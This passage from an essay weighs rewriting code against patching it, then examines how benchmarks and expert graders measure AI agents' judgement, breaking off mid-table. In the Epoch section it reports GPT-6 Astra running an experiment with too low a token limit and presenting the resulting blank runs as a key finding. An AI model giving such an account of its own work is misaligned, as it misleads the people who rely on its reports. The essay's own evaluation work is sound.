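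The debt metaphor uses the right quantities but makes them sound better known than they are. Unlike a borrower, who usually knows the interest rate, a programmer has to guess how much extra work bad code will cause. That work arises only when somebody asks for a change, so bad code that nobody touches again adds none.

The best-known argument against rewriting software from scratch is Joel Spolsky's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000), published on his blog, Joel on Software. Netscape, which made an early web browser, had gone almost three years without a major release while it rewrote its code, and it lost its market in the meantime. Spolsky argues that programmers want to rewrite because reading code is harder than writing it, so they mistake unfamiliar code for bad code. A simple function to display a window may have grown to two pages, but the odd lines are bug fixes, such as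 one for a computer that is short of memory and another for a user who pulls out a floppy disk too early. Each bug may have taken weeks of real use to discover, and a rewrite would lose the fixes.

Spolsky accepts that old code can be badly organised, slow or ugly, but thinks programmers can fix each fault within the existing program, rewriting a slow part if necessary. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, calls this mostly good advice and says that developers of the Linux operating system tend to turn old code into new code step by step. This is a third option, because a long series of small changes can eventually replace a design.

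Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, held a different view of what a program contains. His *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a team that set out to extend another team's compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The new team had the full code, extensive documentation and personal advice from the original team. In several major cases, it still proposed additions that made no use of the existing design, which the documentation discussed at length. The original team spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without such advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

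Naur concluded that a program's design exists mainly in its makers' heads, as what he called a theory. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify the way it is written, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur argued that rules can't capture this last ability, which makes it tacit knowledge. There are usually many correct ways to make a change, and only someone with the theory can tell which fit the design.

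Naur considered a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought a new team should normally discard the code and solve the problem afresh, because building a theory to fit someone else's code is slow and frustrating, and the theory may not match the code anyway.

Spolsky and Naur both found old code hard to read. Spolsky thought this difficulty misleads programmers into rewriting, while Naur thought it was a real problem that can justify a rewrite once the original team has gone. Each offers at most a few cases as evidence, and their advice fits different situations. Spolsky's suits a program that has thousands of users and needs few changes, because keeping the old bug fixes matters more than understanding them. Naur's looks better when a program needs constant change and nobody understands it. To tell which situation they are in, programmers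 have to know about the staff and the company's plans as well as the code.

### A break-even calculation

Some invented numbers show how the choice depends on the future. Suppose that the patch to the returns panel takes 2 days and leaves the code in a state where each later change takes 3. A rewrite takes 20 days, and each later change then takes 1. With *N* later changes, the totals are

patch = 2 + 3*N*,  rewrite = 20 + *N*.

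| Later changes | Patch, total days | Rewrite, total days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 11 | 23 |
| 9 | 29 | 29 |
| 20 | 62 | 40 |

The totals are equal at *N* = 9. The break-even point is the extra effort the rewrite takes divided by the effort it saves on each later change, here 18 / 2. A test that scores only the present change sets *N* to zero, so it always favours the patch.

In practice, nobody knows *N*. Suppose the company is equally likely to drop the dashboard after 2 more changes or keep it for 20. The average is 11, which is above the break-even point. Rewriting now takes 31 days on average and patching takes 35, so rewriting is faster on average, although half the time it would take 14 days longer. But the programmer can also patch now, make the next two changes in the old code, and rewrite only if the company keeps the dashboard. That takes 8 days if the company drops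 it and 46 if it doesn't, or 27 on average. The best choice is therefore to patch today and perhaps rewrite later, but this depends on when the company will decide whether to keep the dashboard.

Rewrites also fail. Let *q* be the chance that the team spends the 20 days, gives up and goes back to patching. The break-even point becomes

*N* = (9 + *q*) / (1 − *q*).

If a rewrite has a one-in-four chance of failure, the number of changes needed to justify it rises from 9 to just over 12, and with an even chance it rises to 19. In the example with an average of 11 changes, a one-in-four chance of failure raises the average time for rewriting now from 31 days to 37, so patching takes less time. A rewrite that seems to work but drops something important is a worse failure, because the damage may cost more than all the programming.

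### What a test of one change can reward

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench don't usually measure how long the work takes, so a patch and a rewrite that both pass the tests get the same score. A rewrite is still more likely to fail, because it changes more code and could break something or remove a function that the tests call by name.

A grader that runs only the tests for one change gives the same score to a patch that fits the design and a clumsy one that damages it, as long as both pass. Maintainers reject many changes that pass their tests. A rewrite that prepares a program for ten likely changes also scores no better than a needless one. Training a model on these scores would therefore teach it little about when to patch and when to rewrite. To measure the benefit of a design, a benchmark has to include some of the later changes.

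### Successive changes to the same code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) has agents build a program and then extend it several times. It contains 36 problems with a total of 196 stages, or checkpoints. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, the agent can't see the tests, and each stage starts from the agent's own earlier code. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python files for text. The tool must later support two more languages, match patterns in the structure of code, automatically fix what it finds, and finally support three further languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into its first version will have to undo them.

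No agent in the original study solved a whole problem. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score, 16.3%. The strict score counts a stage only if the code passes all the tests for that stage and earlier ones. When only the stage's own tests count, the best score is 32.1%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5.5 passes the tests of core functions on 74.0% of stages. Many of the failures thus involve error handling and unusual cases, so the low strict scores reflect more than bad design.

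Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. They gave each function a weight,

mass = number of independent paths × √(lines of code),

and defined erosion as the share of total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Erosion rises when an agent keeps adding branches to a few large functions. In one problem, the main function that Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the model wrote out nearly identical branches for seven options. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human projects. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last, which looks like Cunningham's interest, though later stages may simply be harder.

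But cleaner code didn't lead to more solved stages. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid bloated code, its code's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Perhaps erosion doesn't measure what makes code easy to change. Or the problems may be too short for good design to help, since none has more than seven changes after the first version.

Testing whether earlier code makes later tasks harder requires giving agents the same task with different histories. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. All ten combinations of coding system and model did worse on their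 own code, by 5.6 percentage points on average. When the earlier tests also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points.

Most of this gap came from mistakes that the agents had already made. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code was already failing tests from an earlier change when the new task began, and agents ended with every test passing in only 1.9% of those cases. Where the inherited code passed its tests, agents did about as well as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, 95% confidence interval -0.5 to 6.1). Pan and colleagues conclude that the problems agents leave for later agents are mainly broken behaviour, not code that is harder to maintain. But structural problems had little chance to develop in this study, because the median project had 1,744 lines, the median change was 17 lines, and no task followed more than two earlier changes.

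Another experiment did find that agent-written code can be harder for a model to work on, even when it passes its tests. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the bodies of some functions from benchmark projects and had agents rewrite them from a description. They kept the versions that passed the project's existing tests. The same model then tried to solve the original benchmark issue on both the agent's version and the human one. Across four models and four benchmarks, success was lower on the agent's version in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. Most standard measures of complexity didn't explain the difference. The differences most clearly linked to lower success were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

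This is in effect a small experiment on rewriting, and it supports Spolsky. The new functions passed every existing test but handled unusual cases differently from the human code, and the difference seems to have mattered for later work. The comparison may favour human code, since the final tests come from a fix that somebody wrote for the human version. The models were also older than those in Pan and colleagues' study, which may partly explain the different results.

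These benchmarks are all closer to real maintenance than a test of one change, but their builders still settle much of what makes it hard to choose between rewriting and patching. They select the changes and their order, and every program is certain to be changed again. A failed rewrite would interrupt no customer's work. In both SlopCodeBench and Pan and colleagues' study, the next maintainer is always an agent that starts a fresh session with only the code and the new request. In Naur's terms, the team breaks up after every change. Companies can avoid this, for example by having the same engineers supervise the agents for years, so they may see less decline than these tests show.

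### Refactoring and whole-program reimplementation

Refactoring suites directly test changes to a program's structure. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 large refactorings from open-source projects, which on average changed 92 files and about 2,600 lines. Each task has two versions, one with a detailed description of the refactoring (about 1,900 characters) and one that names only an area to improve (about 38 characters). An attempt that breaks the project's tests scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the share of automatic checks it passes, which test whether old code patterns were removed and new ones added.

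GPT-5.2, the best model in the study, scored 69.6% when given the detailed description and 7.9% when given only the area. Having the model write a plan first raised the area-only score to 15.1%. The score rose to 20.6% when the model wrote several plans and a judge that knew the human solution picked the closest one. Newer models may do better, but the gap between the scores with and without the detailed description shows how much of the problem was already solved in that description.

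The score measures agreement with one team's choice, so poor judgement may not fully explain the low result. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that other refactorings can be valid, and they don't know how well human developers would score. In one failure they describe, an agent added a small compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements. They call such workarounds lazy, but this patch might be the right choice in a program that won't be used for much longer.

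*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 170 real refactorings in seven programming languages, excluding tasks that were too simple or affected too few files. The best model completed 41.2% of them. Both suites consist only of cases where developers did refactor, so an agent never gets credit for leaving the code alone. Yet agents also refactor when they shouldn't. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) finds that agents that refactor code while fixing an issue often lack the reasoning to tell whether the refactoring is necessary and safe. A test of whether agents choose well between rewriting and patching would have to mix programs that need a new design with programs that don't, and give the agent enough information to tell them apart.

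Whole-program reimplementation is the other extreme, because the agent has no old code to patch. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which METR helped to develop, an agent has to recreate one of 25 command-line programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and use some example tests. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones that make up about a third of the total.

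Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't strictly count as solved. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's release with 56%, and no model solved the most complex tasks. The models may have seen some of the original programs in training, but they also recreated several that they showed no sign of having memorised.

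This is strong evidence that agents can design and build a substantial program, since nobody tells them how to structure it. But somebody has already decided that the program needs replacing and what the replacement must do. Epoch AI describes the original program, its documentation and the examples as "a precise specification". Every quirk of the old program counts as correct, so the agent never has to find out which ones users need. MirrorCode shows that the 20 days in the break-even example may shrink to one, but it provides no information about how many changes will come later.

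### If rewriting becomes cheap

Choosing between rewriting and patching may no longer need much judgement if a rewrite costs little enough. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting, and lists recent or planned rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord and GitHub. At GitHub, agents helped to move the software that runs its Copilot coding agent into 800,000 lines of Rust, a programming language. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of model use.

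Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how the choice between rewriting and patching changes when a rewrite takes much less work. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had 535,496 lines of code in the Zig language and wanted fewer crashes. In a passage quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner estimates that a rewrite would have taken a small team a full year, with no benefit to users in the meantime. That ruled out a rewrite by hand, so Sumner decided to spend a week testing whether a new Claude model could rewrite Bun in Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun and employs its team. Anthropic's coding tool has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner wrote that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) checked a copy of the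 tool and found convincing signs that it used the Rust version.

When a trial takes a week, a team can try a rewrite and look at the result, so it has less to predict and mistakes waste less time. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in May, said that Bun could now probably move to any language in a week or two, so even Rust was "expendable". Trying the rewrite is a good approach for many small programs. If an agent can rewrite an internal tool overnight and its three users can report any problems in the morning, the team has little reason to agonise over the decision.

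In general, the arithmetic is less favourable to rewriting. If agents cut all the times in the returns-panel example to a tenth, the break-even point is still 9 changes, because patches become faster too. A wrong choice does waste less time: with 20 later changes, patching would waste about two days instead of 22. But checking may not speed up as much as writing. Suppose that writing takes no time, and checking takes 6 days for the rewrite and half a day for the patch. Suppose also that checking each later change takes half a day in the old code and a quarter of a day in the new. The break-even point then rises to 22 changes, so faster writing could make patching the better choice more often.

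The hardest thing to check in a rewrite is whether it has lost any behaviour. When Anthropic moved the interface through which customers' programs use Claude from Python to Rust, Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that the company then had to work out how to check that the new version matched the old one. Users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers, and it is hard to define correct behaviour so that it includes them all. Anthropic used the existing system as the reference, and teams of agents tracked down the differences. A company could do the same with the returns panel by running both versions side by side for a month. This would catch differences in the daily figures, but not in a report that the auditor requests once a year.

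In a September comment, Willison (2026) explains why rewrites rarely succeed. The business depends on the old system, so that system keeps changing while another team builds its replacement. The old system's developers know their work will soon be obsolete and do as little as possible, so its technical debt grows. A rewrite that takes a week avoids much of this problem. But the company still needs time to move its data and users to the new version, and it must be able to return to the old one if something goes wrong.

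Naur's argument bears most on the work of reviewing a rewrite. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* points out that old code has survived human review, testing and real use, even if an AI originally wrote it, whereas its replacement has "no validated quality yet". Naur recommended starting afresh because the new team would come to understand the program by solving the problem themselves. If an agent writes 800,000 lines, people don't gain that understanding unless they study the code afterwards, which is the slow work the rewrite was supposed to avoid. A future agent may be able to reread all the code before each change, so that no human needs to understand it, but the experiments on successive changes don't yet show agents doing this reliably.

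The published successes also come from companies with an interest in the result. Anthropic and GitHub sell coding agents, and firms seldom write long articles about rewrites they abandoned. More importantly, the rewrites of Bun, Copilot's software and Anthropic's interface were all ports, which moved a program to another language and were largely supposed to preserve its behavior. The old program could therefore serve as a reference for the new one, much as in MirrorCode. A rewrite meant to change how people work has no such reference, so somebody has to decide which of the old program's behaviors were bug fixes and which were bugs.

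## Tests that grade judgement itself

When a company rewrites a program to change how people work, evaluators can't grade the new program by comparing it with the old one. Some evaluators instead describe a realistic job to the agent in loose terms, withhold the standard of success, and ask people who do that job whether they would use the result.

Suppose evaluators ask an AI agent to design a new test of whether AI systems can run scientific experiments. They could tell it that the test must take a skilled person about eight hours, that a program must be able to score it, and that guessing must not be enough to pass. The agent could then work through these requirements one by one. If the evaluators ask only for a good test, the agent has to work out what would make one worth running. A researcher who builds such tests then reads the proposal and decides whether to spend a month on it. The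 researcher might reject it for a reason nobody would have thought to list, such as a model being able to read the answers in the scoring program's error messages.

A test can fairly withhold its grading standard from the agent only if a competent newcomer could infer that standard from the materials. If a company always draws its bar charts in blue and nobody shows the agent an example, evaluators learn nothing about the agent's judgement from a red chart. They therefore have to decide how much background to supply, and ideally they give a person the same brief and background.

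### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest evidence on public models' ability to speed up AI research. Besides updating METR's time horizons, it includes tasks that depend heavily on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which is METR's own field, and METR's researchers scored the designs.

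Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives two versions of the result. In one, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In the other, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

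The two versions are compatible if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR, or if the rating applies to a model's work overall and "useful" applies to single designs. METR could then call a model borderline even if its staff didn't want to run any of the model's designs. The rating is the better guide to how well the newest models do, because it is in METR's own words and distinguishes them from last year's models. It doesn't imply that METR has started to use evaluations designed by AI.

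Whether an evaluation is useful to METR also depends on what METR already has. METR may have no use for a sound design if it has already built something similar, and it may welcome a rough one that covers a gap. Usefulness depends on circumstances like these in most jobs, so it is reasonable to test, but another organisation might have marked the same designs differently.

The change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is evidence of progress on work that no program can check. It doesn't show how fast that progress is, because nobody knows how far apart the two verdicts are. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

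In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This tests whether a model can recognise good work, separately from whether it can produce it.

Philosophical arguments have no official scores, so evaluators usually rely on agreement among people who know the subject. Suppose six philosophers rate the same hundred arguments. The evaluators compare each philosopher's ratings with the average of the other five to see how well one competent person's ratings predict the others'. They then do the same with the model's ratings. If the philosophers typically reach a correlation of 0.6 and the model reaches 0.4, the model has fallen short of human performance. But a model with better judgement than the panel would also disagree with it and get a low score. To find out whether the model's judgement was better or worse, the evaluators would have to show the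 panel its reasons and see whether anyone changed their mind.

METR had earlier seen strong technical work and weak judgement in the same model. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5, which solved some that had been too hard for every public model METR had previously evaluated. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A single task is weak evidence of how often this problem occurs. But choosing the measure of success is part of problem framing, and benchmark designers normally make that choice for the model.

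### Epoch AI's own work as a test

In its Epoch Automation Reports series, Epoch AI has tried a similar approach on a wider range of jobs, all of which its staff do regularly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 set-up in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the background that a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

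Epoch scored the results against rubrics of the points on which it would evaluate an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

This test still uses written criteria, in the form of rubrics. But the rubrics come from an organisation that needs this work done and has to decide whether to publish it, so their points are more likely to matter than if an outsider had written them.

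The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other language models but set too low a limit on the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, that they could use. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

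To illustrate the effect of this kind of mistake with invented numbers, suppose the models would have answered 70% of the questions correctly with enough tokens. If 22% of the runs come back empty and count as wrong, the measured score is about 55%. The output looks finished because the program ran without crashing and the report has a clear finding. An experienced researcher who saw that about a fifth of the runs were blank would suspect the set-up first. Someone could add "check for blank answers" to the instructions, but no list can cover every case where a result is more likely to come from the set-up than from the thing under study. Noticing such cases is the general skill.

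Epoch gave Fable 5.1 a graphic design task along with many examples of Epoch's style. The model produced a chart with so much information that it failed to communicate, while an Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one. This is close to a direct test of tacit knowledge, because Epoch conveyed the standard through examples. Fable evidently didn't learn from them how much to leave out. But this is only one chart, and the designer had probably absorbed far more of the house style than the examples contained. A designer who had never worked at Epoch would be a fairer comparison.

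Epoch also dropped one task from the set, making basic charts, because a model had become good enough at it. Fable 5.1 can make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. That is better evidence of automation than any score in the study, because people are using the output. The change was also fast. In February, AI had failed every task that an Epoch researcher tried to hand over to it, and the researcher forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

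If the dropped task had stayed in as a twelfth task with a score of 100%, and every task had counted equally, the leading models would have averaged about 68%. A test that removes each task once models can do it will always consist of tasks they can't yet do, however much work they have taken over. To track automation over time, Epoch would need to count the removed tasks as well as the remaining ones.

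Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch's standard when Hong tested them in November, yet they lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record and more than the earlier trend would have predicted. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. A model can therefore set a record on the index and still produce work that one fairly demanding employer would send back. The work may still have improved along with the score, since a verdict of "not yet" doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a wide one.

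### Why 65% of the points is not 65% of the way

Hong and colleagues write that if an employee had submitted any of the work that earned these scores, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions. They also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, partly because they may have earned their points on the easier items.

There is an arithmetical reason too. Suppose a deliverable is usable only if it meets all of *n* points, and the model meets each point with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then

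share of deliverables that are complete = *p*ⁿ.

If a deliverable is graded on ten points and has a 95% chance of meeting each, the average score is 95%, but only about 60% of deliverables (0.95¹⁰) meet all ten, so about two in five still need repair. The table shows the share of complete deliverables for other values.

| Average score | 5 points needed | 10 points needed | 20 points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
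| 65% | 12% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For work that must get ten points right, raising the average from 65% to 80% adds 10 percentage points to the share of finished deliverables, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 30. Scores can therefore rise for years while people still repair nearly everything, and then a small further gain can automate a large part of the work. Hong and colleagues expect something like this, with one task after another passing the threshold, as the basic chart did. The fact that Epoch has automated little at 65% does not rule out a rapid change soon, because one would see the same thing shortly before it.

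The formula assumes that failures are independent, and they often aren't. A model that misunderstands the brief may miss eight points in one deliverable and none in the next. With ten points per deliverable, an average of 95% means that 95% of deliverables meet every point if the points always succeed or fail together, but only 50% do if no deliverable misses more than one. An average of 65% is compatible with any share from zero to 65%. Benchmark builders can remove this uncertainty by also publishing the share of deliverables that met every point, which is how APEX-Agents calculates its headline score.

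Two outputs could also earn the same number of points but leave a person with very different amounts of work. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours and checking the AI's version takes one. If the only fault is a few wrong labels that take an hour to correct, the person has saved eight hours. If the fault is a token limit that ruined the experiment, the person may have to redo the whole task, and has lost the hour spent checking.

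However, requiring every point can make AI look worse than it is. Some points on a rubric are preferences, and employees often hand in flawed drafts. Epoch's 100% marks the level at which AI would automate a task, but a new employee might score lower on a first attempt without asking any questions. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had already merged, so a perfect score may be a poor measure of human performance. The most useful addition to a test like Epoch's would be to have new employees do the same tasks under the same rules.

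### How far to trust the graders

Tests that rely on expert graders are usually small, because grading takes so long. Suppose a model does 11 tasks once each and none of the results is acceptable. If the tasks were a random sample of a job, the highest success rate that would still produce 11 failures at least 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%.

So a test of this size can't distinguish a model that never does acceptable work from one that does it in a fifth of cases. People also chose Epoch's tasks rather than sampling them at random, which adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out. Average scores are uncertain too. If a model's scores typically vary by 20 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. With that much error, a score of 65% is still clearly well short of 100%, but the test can't rank two models that score 65% and 60%.

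Experts also disagree with each other. Researchers often correct the rate of agreement for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two graders who each accept 30% of outputs at random will agree 58% of the time, since they both accept 9% and both reject 49%. If two graders with the same acceptance rate agree 80% of the time, their kappa is 0.52, or about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

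A low kappa can mean that some graders are wrong, as when two engineers disagree about whether a program loses data, which they can settle by running it. It can also mean that competent graders want different things, as when two designers disagree about a chart. Averaging the designers' votes produces a score that reflects neither one's taste. When the work has a particular user, that person's verdict is more informative than a panel's, but evaluators should then limit their conclusion to that user, just as Epoch's results apply most directly to Epoch.

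The graders may also be biased against the models, because they could be judging their own replacements. Epoch's staff have an interest in whether AI can do Epoch's work, and METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, so they may look harder for faults in a model's work than in a colleague's. But overworked researchers also have a reason to be generous to anything that would save them a week of work. Epoch has decided to hand over part of its chart-making to AI, which suggests that its staff are willing to accept AI work when it is good enough.

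Hiding the author's identity helps with both biases. Evaluators can mix human work in with the AI's and ask graders for a verdict on each piece, as METR did with the maintainers. Authorship is harder to hide in reports and graphics than in a short code change, because graders who have read a lot of AI prose will often recognise it. The human pieces are still worth including because they show how often the graders would reject a colleague's work.

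Replacing the experts with a model would solve the problem of cost, and AI judges already grade many benchmarks, but a judge can share the weaknesses of the model it grades. A judge that read only Astra's report on its pilot experiment would have found a clear claim with supporting figures. To discover the mistake, it would have had to open the records, find the blank answers and identify the token limit as a possible cause, which Astra itself failed to do. METR's result on philosophical arguments is a further reason for caution, because much of a research report consists of arguments that a judge has to evaluate.

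A judge that makes few mistakes can still give a badly wrong total when most of the work is poor. Suppose that 10% of a model's outputs are acceptable, and that an AI judge passes 95% of the acceptable ones but also 10% of the rest. It will pass 9.5% + 9% = 18.5% of all outputs, nearly double the true figure, and about half of those it passes will be bad. Evaluators can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates. Let *a* be the share of outputs the judge passes, *t* the share of acceptable outputs it passes and *f* the share of unacceptable ones it passes. Then

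true acceptable share = (*a* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

which in the example gives (0.185 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.10.

The correction works only if *f* is up to date, and *f* tends to rise as models' bad outputs become more convincing. That rise may be part of why the AI judge for the Remote Labor Index overrated newer models. People therefore have to regrade a sample of every new model's work, especially the outputs that the judge passed.

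### Making tasks a by-product of engineering work

Cost and time limit how much even specialist evaluators can do. In September, METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the model's release. It ran a few of its own tests, including Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. But it based its assessment mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. Those scores were already available, whereas someone has to read each research report carefully.

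A proposal from May 2026 would make such tests less work to build by collecting them from jobs that engineers are doing anyway. Before starting a job, an engineer saves a copy of the project and writes a rough note of what they want to achieve, then does the job as usual and saves the result. Afterwards, an AI model expands the note into a specification that an agent could carry out, and drafts grading conditions for an AI judge. The engineer checks carefully that both are sensible. An agent then gets the old copy of the project and the new specification, and either the AI judge or the engineer grades what it produces.

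The engineer can grade quickly because they have just spent days learning what the project does and where the difficulties lie, which an outside expert would have to learn first. They also only have to judge whether the output could have replaced their own work. The proposal estimates that this takes less than 5% of the time that making the task took. At 5%, twenty gradings would take as long as the original work.

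Suppose the job took 20 hours. The engineer can grade an attempt in an hour, and an outsider might need five. To test six models with three attempts each, the engineer would spend 18 hours and the outsider 90. The real saving could be larger, because many attempts fail obviously and take only a few minutes to reject. Graders spend most of their time on results that are nearly good enough. The company also learns which of its own jobs it could hand to an agent.

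The proposal addresses a bias in existing tests of long tasks. In real software work, long jobs probably have less certain goals than short ones, and it is probably harder to tell whether the result is right. But test builders tend to leave such jobs out, so the long tasks that remain are unusually clear. An agent can also measure its own progress on them and keep improving until it succeeds. Collecting whatever tasks engineers happen to be working on would bring back some of the less clear ones.

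But expanding the note into a full specification removes some of what makes the job hard to specify. The engineer may have started with "make imports less fragile" and discovered only on the second day that the real problem was how the program handled dates. If the specification mentions dates, the agent doesn't have to discover this itself. The effect can be very large, as the gap between GPT-5.2's two scores in CodeTaste suggests. Evaluators could measure it by also running the agent on the original rough note and having the engineer grade both results. The difference between the grades would show how much the agent gained from the engineer's discoveries.

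Engineers are good but imperfect graders of their own jobs. Someone who has just solved a problem one way may undervalue a different solution. Engineers also forget the details over time, so grading a new model in six months will take longer than grading one now. The method also records only finished jobs. If an engineer looked into a request and rightly decided to change nothing, there is no solution to save, so the collection misses a case that would have tested judgement particularly well.

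Strategy documents and exploratory research projects are hard to grade against conditions that a judge can check, and even the people who produced them may not know for a year whether they were any good. Evaluators can test the judgement this work requires indirectly, by setting a large goal with a clear measure of success and letting the agent decide what to try first and when to give up. An agent that reaches the goal has shown enough judgement for that goal, but when an agent fails, someone has to read through days of its work to find out whether it chose badly or simply wrote faulty code.

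## What saturation does and does not imply

Tests that depend on expert judges are slow and small, so most claims about AI at work still rest on large benchmarks that a program can score. When the top scores on one of these benchmarks approach the maximum, it does not follow that AI can now do the work or that the test was never any good, though some people draw one conclusion or the other.

### Measuring saturation

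In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level that seems achievable on it. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near that level, the researchers call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still pull ahead.

Their saturation index measures how tightly the five best models cluster. Let *s*₁ and *s*₅ be the first and fifth scores, written as fractions, and *n* the number of items. The expected random error in the gap between the two scores is

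SE = √[ (*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n* ],

and the index is

*S* = exp(−*R*²),  where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

An index near 1 means the gap between the top five models' scores is small compared with random error. On MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The error is 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the top five were 11.4 points apart and the index was 0.22.

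Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly ones that large AI developers cite in their reports. The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of them, which the researchers class as high saturation. That count depends heavily on the error formula. The usual formula divides by *n*, but they divide by √*n* so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. With the usual formula, the index for MATH-500 would be 0.14, which they class as low. Across all 60 benchmarks, switching to the usual formula changed the ranking by saturation only slightly (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class.

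The index also leaves out the second condition, that scores are close to the ceiling. LiveBench had an index of 0.99 even though its top scores were about 79%, which the researchers interpret as stagnation.

Older benchmarks and those with fewer items tended to be more saturated. The effect of size comes partly from the formula, since more items mean a smaller error and a lower index. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, although the researchers could not fully separate this from the effect of age. Keeping the test data private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either.

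### Four causes of a near-ceiling score

A score may be near the ceiling because models have gained the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. But the answers may also have leaked into the models' training data (contamination). Or developers may have trained models towards the test's format, so that they do well on questions of that type without being as good at the underlying work. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) calls an extreme form of this "benchmaxxing". Scores may also stop rising because the items that models still fail are faulty, and even a correct answer would be marked wrong.

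New items can help to tell these causes apart, as long as they are sound and as hard as the old ones:

| Why the old score is near its ceiling | Score on new items in the same format | Score on the same skill in another format |
|---|---|---|
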